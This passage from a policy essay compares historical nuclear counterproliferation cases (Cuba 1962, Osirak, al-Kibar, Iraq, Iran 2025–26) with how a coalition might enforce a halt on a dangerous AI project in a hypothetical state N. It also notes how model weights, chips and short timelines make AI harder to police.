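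Some Iranian politicians wanted to go further and leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* quotes their complaint that supervision had become "a tool for identifying and targeting" Iran's assets. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the secretary of Iran's security council said the country remained committed to having no nuclear weapons but might still leave the treaty.

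### The cases side by side

| | Cuba, 1962 | Osirak, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Regional vote | None | None | UN for inspections; disputed for the 1998 bombing and the invasion | None; attackers claimed self-defence |
| Evidence | Strong and public | Real reactor, disputed purpose | Strong, but published later | Good from inspectors, false before the invasion | Real uranium, no proof of a decision to build a bomb |
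| Warning | 39 hours | None | None | Years of demands, then 48 hours | Talks, then surprise attacks |
| Limits | Weapons shipments only | One site | One building | Dropped in 2003 | Narrow American strikes in 2025, wide war in 2026 |
| Target's reaction | Turned back, then bargained | Hid its programme | Denied and demolished | Obstructed inspectors, then fought | Small reply to the United States in 2025, large in 2026; inspectors shut out |
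| Third parties | Regional support | Condemnation, no penalty | Mostly silence | United at first, then split | Split; neighbours drawn in |
| Effect on programme | Missiles left Cuba | Disputed | No known rebuilding | Ended by 1991, but not believed | Bomb delayed by perhaps six months |

Restraint was most clearly associated with terms that the target could meet and be seen to meet. Khrushchev could withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and American pilots could count them as they left. He also received concessions in return, one of which he had to keep secret. Saddam had no such way out in 2003, because the demand had expanded from giving up his weapons to giving up power. The chance of punishment after compliance (*q* in the terms used for N) had risen almost to one.

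Iran provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same attackers struck it in both 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 the United States hit three nuclear sites and sent a message that the strikes were over. Iran's response was largely symbolic. The February 2026 attack killed Iran's leader, and Iran retaliated with nearly all the force it had. The second attack's wider aims and greater force probably explain much of the difference. But Iran had also learned by then that restraint after the first attack did not prevent another, so the two responses are not independent.

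Letting the other side save face also seems to have helped. Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor, and Khrushchev could say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. This is a problem for a coalition that wants to be open, because the silence that may have kept Syria quiet also prevented everyone else from judging the evidence. A private demand followed by publication a week later, as in the letter to N, would get some of the benefits of both silence and openness.

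Enforcement with a mandate or a warning did not consistently turn out more peacefully. Israel's surprise attacks on Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007 had no mandate and met no military response, while the later effort to disarm Iraq had the strongest mandate and ended in an invasion. But neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was in a position to fight Israel. A warning probably matters more against a state that can retaliate, because its officers may otherwise mistake a limited action for a larger one. The 1962 submarine incident shows that the warning also has to reach the officer who controls the weapon.

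After the strikes on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran's nuclear sites, the target state concealed its activities whether or not it retaliated. Concealment was common where the target suspected inspectors of helping its enemies, a suspicion that was partly justified in Iraq and that the IAEA denies in Iran. This is a reason to keep the engineers who check N's cables well away from the coalition's intelligence services and bomber crews, and to tell N in advance that nobody will use the engineers' reports to choose targets, although N would be right to ask who could enforce that promise.

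### What five cases can show

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features. Even if each feature could only be present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most five. A different reading of Iran alone could overturn most of the patterns above.

The cases are also famous, and quiet successes rarely are. Few people outside the field remember that in 1988 the United States pressed Taiwan into closing a reactor it suspected of serving a weapons programme. States also often decide not to attack. The Belfer Center notes that the United States considered striking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War, and Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts such episodes along with actual attacks. China got the bomb, and the two countries have not fought a war since. A full study would have to include cases like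 that.

In four of the five cases, strong states acted against weaker ones. Of the states targeted, only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and Kennedy was trying to remove its missiles from Cuba, not to close the Russian laboratories that designed them. None of the cases involved forcing a nuclear-armed state to stop developing a technology in which it led the world, as a forced halt of American or Chinese AI would. The coalition can learn something about N from these cases, but very little about the two countries whose projects are most dangerous.

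### Where AI differs

If Iran lost its 440 kilograms of uranium, it would have to enrich more. A trained model, however, is a file that can be copied. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. N could copy it over an ordinary fast office connection in under half an hour and keep it on a hand-sized drive. A strike on N's facility could therefore destroy the chips but leave a copy of the model intact, and inspectors would then have nothing to count like the missiles on the ships' decks.

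The chips themselves are more like Osirak. N cannot make them, and if the coalition controls the suppliers, N may be unable to replace them, just as Iraq could not get France to rebuild its reactor. On Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis, a strike is most likely to cause a long delay in states like N and Syria, while China or the United States could rebuild. But France could also have stopped Osirak by withholding the next delivery of fuel. Chips work for years without resupply, so the coalition has no equally quick and peaceful way to stop them.

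Governments owned the missiles and reactors in these cases. A company may own N's data centre, perhaps with foreign investors and customers who would share the loss, so enforcement could anger more third parties. But N's government could save face by closing the project and blaming the company for exceeding its licence, whereas Syria had to invent a way to save face. Owners who care about money may also accept compensation that a general would refuse.

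American sailors in 1962 could let food through because it was easy to tell apart from missiles. The same chips in N may train a forbidden model at night and serve hospitals during the day. An enforcing state cannot easily stop the training without interrupting the hospitals' service, so an action it considers narrow may affect far more people than the destruction of an unfinished reactor did. People in N may also be much angrier about losing a service they use every day than about losing a secret building in the desert. Limiting the chips to slow connections with each other would separate the two uses better than bombing them would.

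A coalition may also have less time than governments had in these earlier cases. Israel had almost six years between Iraq's purchase of Osirak and the strike, and the UN spent nearly twelve years disarming Iraq. Kennedy took six days to choose the quarantine over an air strike, which many of his advisers had favoured at first. N's facility is small enough to leave the coalition years, but a much larger project that had automated its own research might leave its rivals only a few weeks to gather evidence, consult other governments and offer terms. Most of the arrangements made during the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis, including the regional vote, the private messages and the bargain, would then have to exist beforehand.
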